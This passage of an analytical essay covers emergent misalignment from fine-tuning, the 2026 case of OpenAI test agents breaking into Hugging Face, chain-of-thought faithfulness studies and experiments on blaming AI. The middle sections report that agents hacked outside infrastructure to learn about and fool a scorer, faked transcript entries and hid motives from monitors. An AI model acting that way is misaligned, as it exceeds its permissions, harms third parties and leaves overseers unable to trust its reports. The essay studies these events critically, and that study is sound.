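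Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training sets but kept the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. Content in code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content written as advice. If training worked only by changing the model's persona, the format should matter much less.

Misaligned versions of Olmo, an open model, did not all share one internal direction, although earlier work had suggested that all misaligned models do. The directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut the rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

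Li and colleagues' result seems to contradict OpenAI's, which found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model it examined. The two results may be compatible, because the groups used different models and methods. Li and colleagues measured the average difference in activations, which combines everything that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Models trained on code and models trained on advice could share one feature and differ in many others. OpenAI also found that its insecure-code model had the most unusual combination of features.

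Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models they had simply told to be evil. Harm decreased with distance in the fine-tuned models. The instructed models showed no trend on average, though individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the whole model to an evil character. This is correct, but it does not rule out a weaker persona account, in which the character takes over more often in settings like those where it first appeared.

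Distance from the training data does not fully explain the harmful answers. Li and colleagues calculate distance from the requests alone, and Betley and colleagues used the same 6,000 requests for the secure code and the insecure code. Every question is therefore the same distance from both training sets, yet only training on the insecure code makes the model recommend a hitman. Distance helps to predict where harmful answers will appear if training produces them, but something about the replies has to explain why it does.

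### What remains unexplained

It is still unclear why models trained on faulty code also misbehave in other areas. A model could in principle learn to sabotage code and stay pleasant about everything else. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to learn. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of their work, the general solution fits the training examples with less error and survives disturbances better. The blog also reports that AI safety experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict the broad effect. Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no good run that fitted the examples equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

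If the broad solution is easier, the reason is still unexplained. Strengthening an existing feature may take a small change to the weights, while a rule that applies only to code may have to be built from scratch. This is plausible, but confirming it would require tracing the computations that connect the features to the answers, and Wang and colleagues say such work may be needed.

Domingues and colleagues think the competing accounts cannot yet be tested against each other, because each rests on different models, data and training methods. They built a common test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and applied it to eight models and 13 training sets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of harmful answers often misbehaved in quite different ways. Neither a single rate, such as Betley and colleagues' 20%, nor the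 label "evil" shows these differences.

It is also uncertain how often the effect happens outside experiments. Most of the training sets are at least partly artificial. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned before the training. Training a model to cheat on real programming problems caused no broad misalignment, but it made the model more deceptive and increased the activity of feature 10.

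### An agent inside the model, or a mechanism

OpenAI's finding can support talk of an agent. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to its characters, as readers do with people in a novel. On this reading, the toxic persona is such a character, and the feature gives it a stable existence. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, notes that until recently there was no evidence of dedicated mechanisms that produce particular characters, and that earlier theorists had regarded the characters as fleeting. Researchers can now find the same pattern in different models fine-tuned from GPT-4o, and it affects answers about money, marriage and boredom together, much as a character trait does in a person. Some philosophers go further. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*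 (2026) sets out a realist view on which the characters have minds, though not necessarily conscious ones, that arise as user and model try to predict each other.

The same finding can also explain the harmful answers without referring to an agent, beliefs or desires. Feature 10 is a list of numbers that responds to a certain kind of text. Training on bad examples strengthens the feature, and a stronger feature makes harmful words more likely. The researchers called it a persona after reading the passages that activated it, and OpenAI used two names for it, "toxic persona" in the paper and "misaligned persona" in the blog post. If they had called it "villains' dialogue", the experiments would have come out the same and fewer people would imagine somebody inside the model.

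The evidence favours the second reading if "agent" means something that governs itself. Such an agent would act to serve its aims. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and it is hard to see what aim the suggestions about a hitman and old medicine could both serve. A villain's aims would also not weaken because a question was less like the ones in the training set. The model's remarks about being a bad boy add little, because researchers can change what a model writes about itself by steering it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 played an engineer and, when asked, agreed that it was a large language model, but it denied this after researchers steered it away from its usual assistant character.

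Describing models in terms of personas is still useful for making predictions, which is all Dennett asked of the intentional stance. Asking what sort of person would write this code correctly predicts the result of the teaching control, and it takes a few seconds, while finding feature 10 took a research team and an autoencoder with two million features. On questions far from the training data, however, this method predicts more harm than actually occurs. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model behind the characters might have some agency of its own, and finding a feature that selects between characters cannot settle that.

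A user who gets the advice about the hitman and has never heard of the fine-tuning may well conclude that the machine hates people. The designers know that a few thousand examples they chose brought out a kind of character the model had picked up from human writing. On either reading of the persona, their fine-tuning made it shape the model's answers. Betley and colleagues did not choose the advice, though, and in February 2025 hardly anyone could have foreseen it. Developers who fine-tune a model on flawed code today have been warned that it may give harmful answers.

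## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Nobody had told them to do this. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer as well as writing text. Unlike the models that researchers had trained on faulty code, which gave harmful answers with no visible aim, OpenAI's agents worked for days on what looked like a common project, so people immediately asked what they were trying to achieve. Two reports published on 26 August offered an answer, based largely on text the agents had produced while they worked.

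### Early accounts of the motive

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and quoted the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

OpenAI first said that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. The article also claimed that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The August reports contradict this, quoting agents that wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task.

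### What the investigators had to work with

In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent must exploit a security flaw in a program and retrieve a string of data, called the flag, as proof. The instructions allowed only one specified flaw and warned that an agent would fail if it used another route. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, although the benchmark was not meant to include impossible tasks.

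These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the text an agent writes before acting). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

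The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied the rest. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their senders. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent each one and found a likely sender for six more.

However, agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed more convincing ones. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the break-in. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and let them quote only 30 excerpts from the chains of thought verbatim, so they had to paraphrase the others.

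### Inferring an aim

No team could read this much text in six days, so the investigators used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labelled each agent with every motive it expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
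| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Limited to one main motive per agent, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled about 60% of the agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to inspect the labels carefully. An agent trying to see earlier attempts might have been looking for a solution or clues to what the scorer accepts.

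The agents' earlier progress and reasoning are better evidence than these percentages. They had already worked out how to produce their flags, but after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. Another copy of the answer would not have helped them, while details of the scorer might have helped them fool it.

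The agents' conclusion was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. They could have passed by handing in the flags they had, and someone who knew only how the test worked would have expected them to do that and stop. Their further days of work make sense only if they were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer. Dennett's intentional stance works well here, even though the belief that explains the behaviour was false.

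The end of the attack provides less clear evidence. Activity fell after the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, which would be expected if they were looking for such information. But many of the agents had also stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not discover.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead emphasises attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases they kept going because of their reasoning about the scorer. The two reports therefore agree on most of the facts about motive and differ mainly in which facts they emphasise.

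Neither motive explains everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and seem to have joined in hoping to find something interesting.

The use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis is another reason for caution. About 5% of the agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about and made errors they did not catch for some time. They noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt that they would have detected one.

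### Whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons

The account of the agents' motives depends on their chains of thought. Most of the published excerpts are terse but readable, unlike the illegible chains that some reasoning models produce. But a readable reason may not be what caused the action, as with the driving networks that generate verbal explanations.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

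They then trained models on tasks that rewarded following a planted hint even when the answer was wrong. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned doing so in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. A chain of thought may therefore not reveal why a model cheated.

Researchers have found much lower rates of one kind of mismatch in tests without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so the arguments could not have determined the answers. This happened systematically in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Asking the model afterwards does not solve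 the problem, because reasoning models have denied using a hint when experiments showed that they had, as William Walden reported in January 2026.

Other experiments give more support to the investigators' reading. In August 2025, METR repeated the hint test with hints that took several steps to use. The models nearly always wrote out the steps, apparently because they could not manage them otherwise. A break-in lasting days needs far more steps, so the plans in the agents' chains of thought probably helped guide their actions.

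The agents also don't seem to have written these texts for a reader. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that considered faking their chains of thought and found none, although at least 20% showed interest in tampering with other parts of their transcripts. Models are bad at controlling this text. In a study from March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought about 3% of the time, compared with 62% for its final answers. The agents also wrote things that reflected badly on them. One noted that its actions were outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

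That excerpt also points to the influence of other agents, which chains of thought may understate. Over 90% of the agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours joined the attack soon after it began, and many took up a role without much deliberation. They may have joined mainly because the others had, and written about the scorer because the others were writing about it. This influence is simple, more like the professor's remark than a plan with many steps, and models often leave such influences out of their chains of thought.

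Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling some agents that the scorer does not read transcripts and seeing whether they still attack. Neither report describes such a test. OpenAI did compare set-ups, and found that agents working on ExploitGym compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The set-up clearly mattered, but this result does not show which belief or habit it changed.

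### What stayed unexplained

The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not include how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour.

OpenAI offers a partial training explanation. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training had then reinforced this. Unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common. OpenAI believes this began when the model carried over habits from tasks where it was supposed to work in a team. This is all plausible, but OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed". The researchers who studied faulty code trained a second model on secure code and found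 that the effect disappeared. OpenAI has published no comparable experiment, and neither report traces the behaviour to computations inside the model.

Neither report explains why a few agents refused when most of those that recognised the problem carried on. One that refused had read the same kind of messages as the others and wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

### "Rogue", "security incident" and "reward hacking"

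The first people to describe the break-in knew little about its motive. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion "end to end". This was right about the agents' autonomous operation, and the company could say it without knowing why the agents broke in or who ran them. OpenAI (2026) used a phrase that names no culprit, "security incident during model evaluation", in the title of its first statement.

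The word "rogue" spread through the news. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, a Deutsche Welle report that drew on AP, AFP and Reuters, wrote that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue". She did not put the phrase in quotation marks, and the words she quoted from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were "a significant security incident", so "rogue" was probably the journalists' paraphrase.

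Calling an agent "rogue" implies that it has thrown off an authority and follows its own purposes. The agents did break the rules of their task, often knowingly, but the main aim investigators found, a passing score, came from OpenAI. The word fits better where agents dropped their tasks to collect access and credentials for the group. One of them wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Even there, if OpenAI's suggestion about team training is right, the habit originated with the company.

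Akshat Bubna, the chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, told Reuters that a Modal customer had left a system open to anyone on the internet and that "the rogue agent" had used it (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Saying that the customer left the system open is close to calling it misconfigured, which traces the problem to the people who set it up, while calling the agent "rogue" traces it to the machine.

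In August, OpenAI called the behaviour "reward hacking", which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward or makes the reward easier to get. The agents do the hacking, but developers choose the tasks and rewards, so the term draws attention to both. It describes this case imperfectly, because an evaluation score, unlike a training score, normally doesn't change the model, and OpenAI says the agents' effort did not improve the score anyway. The term better describes a habit the model had picked up in training.

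Wijk and colleagues freely describe the agents' excitement, altruism and ethical hesitation. They also trace much of the behaviour to impossible tasks and to the decision to start tens of thousands of agents at once with large budgets. OpenAI had asked the researchers to consider whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) traced the breach to OpenAI itself, writing that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had also focused on the company rather than its agents when he said in July that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which can pursue people and companies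 but not a program.

OpenAI accepted a good deal of responsibility. It wrote that "this incident should never have occurred" and admitted that one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had also run the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. The same post calls what happened "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true of the individual actions. OpenAI did not leave the blame with its agents, nor did it blame an individual employee, as Uber did after the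 red light in San Francisco.

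## Experiments on when people see a machine as acting for itself

In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, the psychologist Adam Waytz argues that the wish to make sense of an unpredictable world leads people to see human qualities in computers, animals and other things that are not human, a habit called anthropomorphism. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought that people came to believe in gods partly from "being placed in an ignorance of causes" while worrying about their future. If Waytz is right, people should see minds most readily in machines whose behaviour they can neither predict nor understand. Experiments can test this, but they cannot show whether the machines have minds.

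### The wish to predict and control

Nicholas Epley, Waytz and John Cacioppo set out the theory behind this claim in 2007. They proposed three influences on anthropomorphism, which *Social Cognition Unbound* lists as elicited agent knowledge, sociality motivation and effectance motivation. The first is that people know a lot about human beings and use that knowledge when they know little about the thing in front of them. The second is their desire for company, and the third is their desire to predict and control what happens around them.

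All three could affect the passenger whose lift opened its doors onto an empty corridor. She knows how people behave but not how lift controllers work. If she is lonely, she may be more inclined to see the lift as a companion. Her wish to know whether it will stop again before her floor is the effectance motive. The theory implies that the same lift will seem more like a person when it is less predictable, or when she has more to lose by failing to predict it.

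Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the part of the theory about prediction and control in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. People anthropomorphised a nonhuman thing more when the researchers made it seem less predictable and, in other studies, when they gave people a stronger incentive to master it. In a final study, anthropomorphising something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

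That last result concerns how well people felt they understood, and people can feel they understand something without predicting it any better. The passenger may relax once she decides that the lift thought someone was waiting, and still not know where it will stop next. The research also dates from before psychologists commonly registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so it needs independent replication more than a recent preregistered study would. *Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind* (2011) cites several other studies in which people who wanted control or predictability saw more mind in something. Its examples are God and other people, so these studies support the general motive better than its application to machines.

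### Unpredictable or unexplained

A machine's behaviour can be unpredictable even when people can explain it. Facebook's researchers could not have predicted the exact strings that Bob and Alice exchanged, but they knew why the chatbots had stopped using ordinary English. Behaviour can also be predictable but unexplained, like the lift's average wait. An experiment that varies only predictability therefore does not show the effect of a missing explanation.

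To test whether an explanation changes how far people see a machine as acting for itself, researchers would have to keep the behaviour the same and vary the explanation. Participants might all watch one video of a Waymo car that stops for a school bus and then drives past it. Some would get no explanation, and others would read Waymo's account of the two conflicting priorities in the car's software. All would then say how far the car was the source of the behaviour, and how far the company was.

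According to Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, an explanation should weaken the impression of a mind if it helps people feel they can predict what the car will do. Waymo's account might do this, because it describes a situation in which the car goes wrong. Even a complete list of the software's numerical weights probably would not. A third group could read that the car "thought it was in the bus's way". This reason explanation might reassure viewers as much as Waymo's technical one, but it would strengthen the impression of a mind rather than weaken it. An experiment that compared only "explanation" with "no explanation" would not detect this difference.

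### Blame when an AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided for itself. They ran five online studies, each with 50 to about 160 participants from the UK and the US. Participants read a short story about the hacking of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, then rated how far each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

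In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system chooses to hack the bank. The 50 people in the first study rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses, and rated the AI 78 and Brown 45 for blame. Of the reasons participants gave for their ratings, 26% concerned intention or foresight and 20% concerned autonomy.

Each participant in the second study read one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown orders the AI to hack the bank. The second repeats the basic story. In the third, Brown only tells the AI that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI then comes to want power, decides that money would bring it influence, and hacks the bank for its own ends. The table gives the average ratings for the AI, then for Brown.

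| What the AI chose | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 62, 82 | 47, 87 | 52, 81 |
| The means only | 80, 51 | 74, 50 | 69, 42 |
| The goal and the means | 78, 48 | 73, 49 | 69, 41 |

Carro and Lagnado take the change between the first two rows as a sign that autonomy matters. It probably does, but Brown's request also changes. In the first version he is "a malicious user" who orders a crime, while in the second he makes an innocent request, for which people would presumably blame him less whatever the AI had done. The rise in ratings of the AI is better evidence for an effect of autonomy, although participants may have rated the AI partly by comparison with Brown.

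Comparing the other two versions avoids this problem, because Brown is innocent in both, and their ratings barely differ. This is surprising, because the AI in the second version pursues a goal that Brown gave it, while the AI in the third has a goal of its own, and only the third comes close to self-governance. Each group had just over 50 people, too few to rule out a small difference. But the scale had room for higher ratings, since human hackers later scored above 90. These participants' ratings seem to have depended on who chose the crime and hardly at all on whose purpose it served.

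They also gave Brown nearly half the maximum blame in the third version, where he had only talked about his plans. People may be reluctant to clear a human of all blame when a story includes one. Some may simply have avoided the bottom of the scale.

The stories limit what can be learned from the study about unexplained behaviour. Every participant read the findings of an investigation, which a passer-by watching a robotaxi would not have. The basic story also states that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so participants did not have to work out that the machine had acted by itself. The ratings are much better evidence about readers of news reports that call an AI "rogue" than about how anyone comes to use that word.

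### The same act by a person, and the developer's share

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI tells Brown to "generate money quickly" and he decides to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown 93 for cause and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for the AI when it made the same decision in the second study. They rated the AI 27 for cause and 26 for blame for giving the vague instruction, compared with about 50 for each when Brown gave it. Participants therefore blamed the machine less than the person in either role.

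The difference was largest when one party carried out the other's order to hack the bank. Participants gave a blame rating of 87 to a human who obeyed the AI and 47 to an AI that obeyed a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse, and so as sharing the intention behind the order, but see the AI as more like a tool. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, though, and their average ages were 38 and 45, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

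The fourth study added the company that had developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown's causal role at 86, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 54. They rated the developer as more able than Brown to foresee the losses (81 to 71), although the developer knew nothing about him or his plan.

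In the version where the AI chooses to hack the bank, the developer had not tested its safety adequately. Participants gave the developer and the AI about equal ratings for causal responsibility. Brown, the user, was rated significantly lower than in the earlier study without a developer, even though he had now left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Learning about the developer's failings thus shifted responsibility away from him, but the AI's ratings hardly changed.

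If this holds outside the laboratory, a company that mentions only its operator after an accident leaves out information that would make people judge the operator more leniently. Uber did this after one of its cars ran a red light in San Francisco. The comparison is loose, because Brown was a customer and Uber's driver was paid to watch the road.

Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since participants still held humans responsible when an AI had chosen how to act. But the gap is supposed to arise only when nobody could have predicted the harm, and in these stories the developer either ignored a warning or skipped tests that experts in the story said could have caught the problem. Almost anyone who believes in a responsibility gap would blame this developer too. A closer test would describe a developer who had tested the system properly and found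 no problems, though even that would not establish who deserves the blame.

The last study split the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, participants rated the tool 78 as a cause and the language model 69. They rated Brown 25, about half his rating when he made the same request to an undivided system. Carro and Lagnado report that dividing the AI also made it seem less of a cause, but they compare the language model's rating with the undivided AI's 80. The tool's rating was almost the same as the undivided AI's.

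A description of a system's parts is a first step towards a mechanistic explanation, but in this study it did not make people treat the machine as a mere mechanism. However, such a description explains very little, because it identifies which component did what but not why the system chose a crime.

### Calling an AI autonomous or sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) compared what else people infer about an AI when they read that it is autonomous with what they infer when they read that it is sentient, or able to sense and feel. The four experiments had 2,702 American participants in total, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

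They first ran small pilot studies of what people understand by the two words. Participants connected autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control. When 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to autonomy, free will and the ability to change one's own goals were among the core ones. This gives some support to Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that the public takes the engineers' word "autonomy" to imply free will. The support is limited because a person may associate free will with autonomy in general and still not expect an "autonomous vacuum cleaner" to have it.

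Participants in the main experiments read about a fictional assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. In the first experiment, 254 people read either that Corion could turn itself on at any time and act completely independently, or that it could do neither. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, then gives up its calculations and reads about wind and heat. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

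On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated Corion's autonomy at 75 on average after reading the autonomous description and 12 after reading the other. This shows mainly that they had understood what they read. But the autonomous description also raised ratings of Corion's ability to feel pain and have other experiences by about 30 points. A second experiment, with 256 people, described Corion as either sentient or not. Reading about its feelings and moods raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points.

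People apparently fill in whatever a description leaves out. In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, every description specified both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, covering all four combinations. Describing Corion as autonomous then had much less effect on whether people thought it could feel, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation compared with 1.3 in the first experiment. Describing it as sentient still raised its perceived autonomy by more than 0.4 standard deviations, down from 1.64.

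This is the closest these experiments come to showing how information changes what people attribute to a machine. Readers told only that a machine acts by itself tend to assume that it also has an inner life, and a plain statement that it has no feelings largely removes that assumption. But telling people what a machine lacks is different from explaining how it works, and people may accept a statement about a fictional assistant more readily than a company's assurance about a real one.

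In all three experiments that varied autonomy, participants who read about an autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AI in general might be harmful. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first and third experiments and a tenth in the fourth. The fourth experiment dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", so some of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from the word "autonomy" itself, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Sentience increased the sense of threat in the second experiment but not in the two larger ones.

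Describing Corion as autonomous had no detectable effect on people's support for government bans on advanced forms of AI. Describing Corion as sentient raised that support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last.

Describing sentience had a larger average effect across all the measures than describing autonomy (0.90 standard deviations compared with 0.70). But Pauketat and colleagues used "autonomous" in a strong sense. Their Corion drops its assigned task because it would rather read about the wind. A driverless taxi that goes where its passenger tells it might produce much weaker reactions.

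### Talking about a robot's mind without believing in it

People who call a computer stubborn may not think it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers often fail to make this distinction. They separate four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people believe that they do, what mental states people attribute to them, and whether attributing such states helps people predict what robots will do. In their view, only the last question is about the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

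Thellman and Ziemke use Donald Duck as an example. Viewers say he is angry with two chipmunks for stealing his popcorn, and they use his anger to follow the story, but they know that a drawing has no feelings. People can treat a robot the same way. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2008 study by Susan Fussell and colleagues as evidence that someone may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind.

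This makes ratings like those in Pauketat and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret. A participant who has just read that Corion feels intense pleasure in a cool breeze may rate its capacity to feel highly only because the story described it that way. The inferences people made beyond the text are more revealing, but they too may be guesses about a character. Carro and Lagnado's blame ratings do not directly measure beliefs about minds, but they leave a similar doubt, because a person can blame an AI on a sliding scale without being prepared to treat it as a culprit.

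Thellman and Ziemke therefore want researchers to measure predictions. They recommend the false-belief task, which psychologists developed to study how children understand other people. A participant and a robot both see the robot's charging station in the kitchen. While the robot is away, the participant sees somebody move the station to the hall. The researcher then asks the participant where the robot will go when its battery runs low.

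Someone who relies on the facts will say the hall. To answer "the kitchen", the participant has to keep track of what the robot has registered, even though it is no longer true. Predicting what OpenAI's agents would do required the same step, because they were wrong about the scorer. Stories in which the robot is right about the world can't distinguish the two ways of thinking, because both give the same answer. The researcher can ask where the robot will go without using the word "believe", and then compare the answer with what the robot does. If people who track what the robot has registered predict better than people who don't, the intentional stance is useful for that robot, whatever either group thinks about robot minds.

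Robots may be harder to understand in this way than people. Thellman and Ziemke imagine walking down a busy street with three robots. One detects objects through walls, one cannot see through glass, and one has roughly human senses. They suspect that people start from what they themselves can see and adjust for each robot, probably not by enough. They present this as a hypothesis to test.

### Whether people expect the robot to be rational

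Predicting a machine's behaviour from its beliefs and desires also requires an assumption about how it will act on them. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) says that most current research leaves out this assumption and so studies only half of the intentional stance. He mainly criticises the InStance test, a questionnaire that Serena Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019 and that he considers the most advanced of its kind. It has 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. In one, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. Participants move a slider between two descriptions, "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

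Datteri accepts that the test is an ingenious way to turn a philosophical idea into a measurement, but doubts that it measures what its designers want it to. Participants may answer insincerely, for instance because they fear the experimenter will laugh at them. The supposedly mechanical descriptions can also include mental terms. Saying that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements" suggests that something inside it represents where her hand is. Above all, a participant who says that iCub was trying to cheat has not said whether iCub can be relied on to choose a sensible way of cheating.

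Datteri illustrates the gap with two people watching a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light has come on. Both think that it wants to recharge and believes the charging station is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most sensible given that desire and belief. The other thinks it follows a fixed rule: when it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. They will usually predict the same movement and give the same answers on a questionnaire about its beliefs and desires. But if someone blocks the usual way into the kitchen, the first observer expects a detour, while the second may expect the robot to push against the obstacle.

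The second observer sees the vacuum cleaner as a mechanism that contains beliefs and desires. Datteri suspects that many people think about robots this way because they know that someone designed the machine. He offers this as something to investigate and has no survey to support it. If he is right, a person who says that a robotaxi "wanted" to get past a school bus may mean something much closer to an engineer's account of the car than to a description of an impatient driver.

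The difference could matter to a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car, because she may assume that it has seen her and wants to avoid hitting her. She is safe only if the car also acts appropriately on what it has detected, which Uber's car in Tempe failed to do.

A proper test needs a definition of rational behaviour, which Dennett declined to give. Datteri suggests starting with a narrow one and cites a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues with 12-month-old babies. The babies repeatedly watched a ball travel along a curved path. One group saw it curve around an obstacle. The other group saw the same curve with the obstacle behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. The researchers then took the obstacle away and showed the ball going either straight to its destination or along the old curve.

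Babies who had seen the ball avoid an obstacle were more surprised when it curved than when it went straight, although they had watched it curve many times and had never seen it go straight. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available route. Datteri proposes adapting this kind of task to robots.

However, the babies' reactions do not show that they attributed beliefs to the ball. An observer can expect a thing to take the most efficient route without crediting it with any mental state. Datteri describes a way of predicting behaviour, which the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis, that requires only a goal and a description of the surroundings. Passing the false-belief task, in turn, does not show that a participant considers the robot rational, because the participant can pass by assuming that it follows a fixed rule of going to where it last detected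 the charging station.

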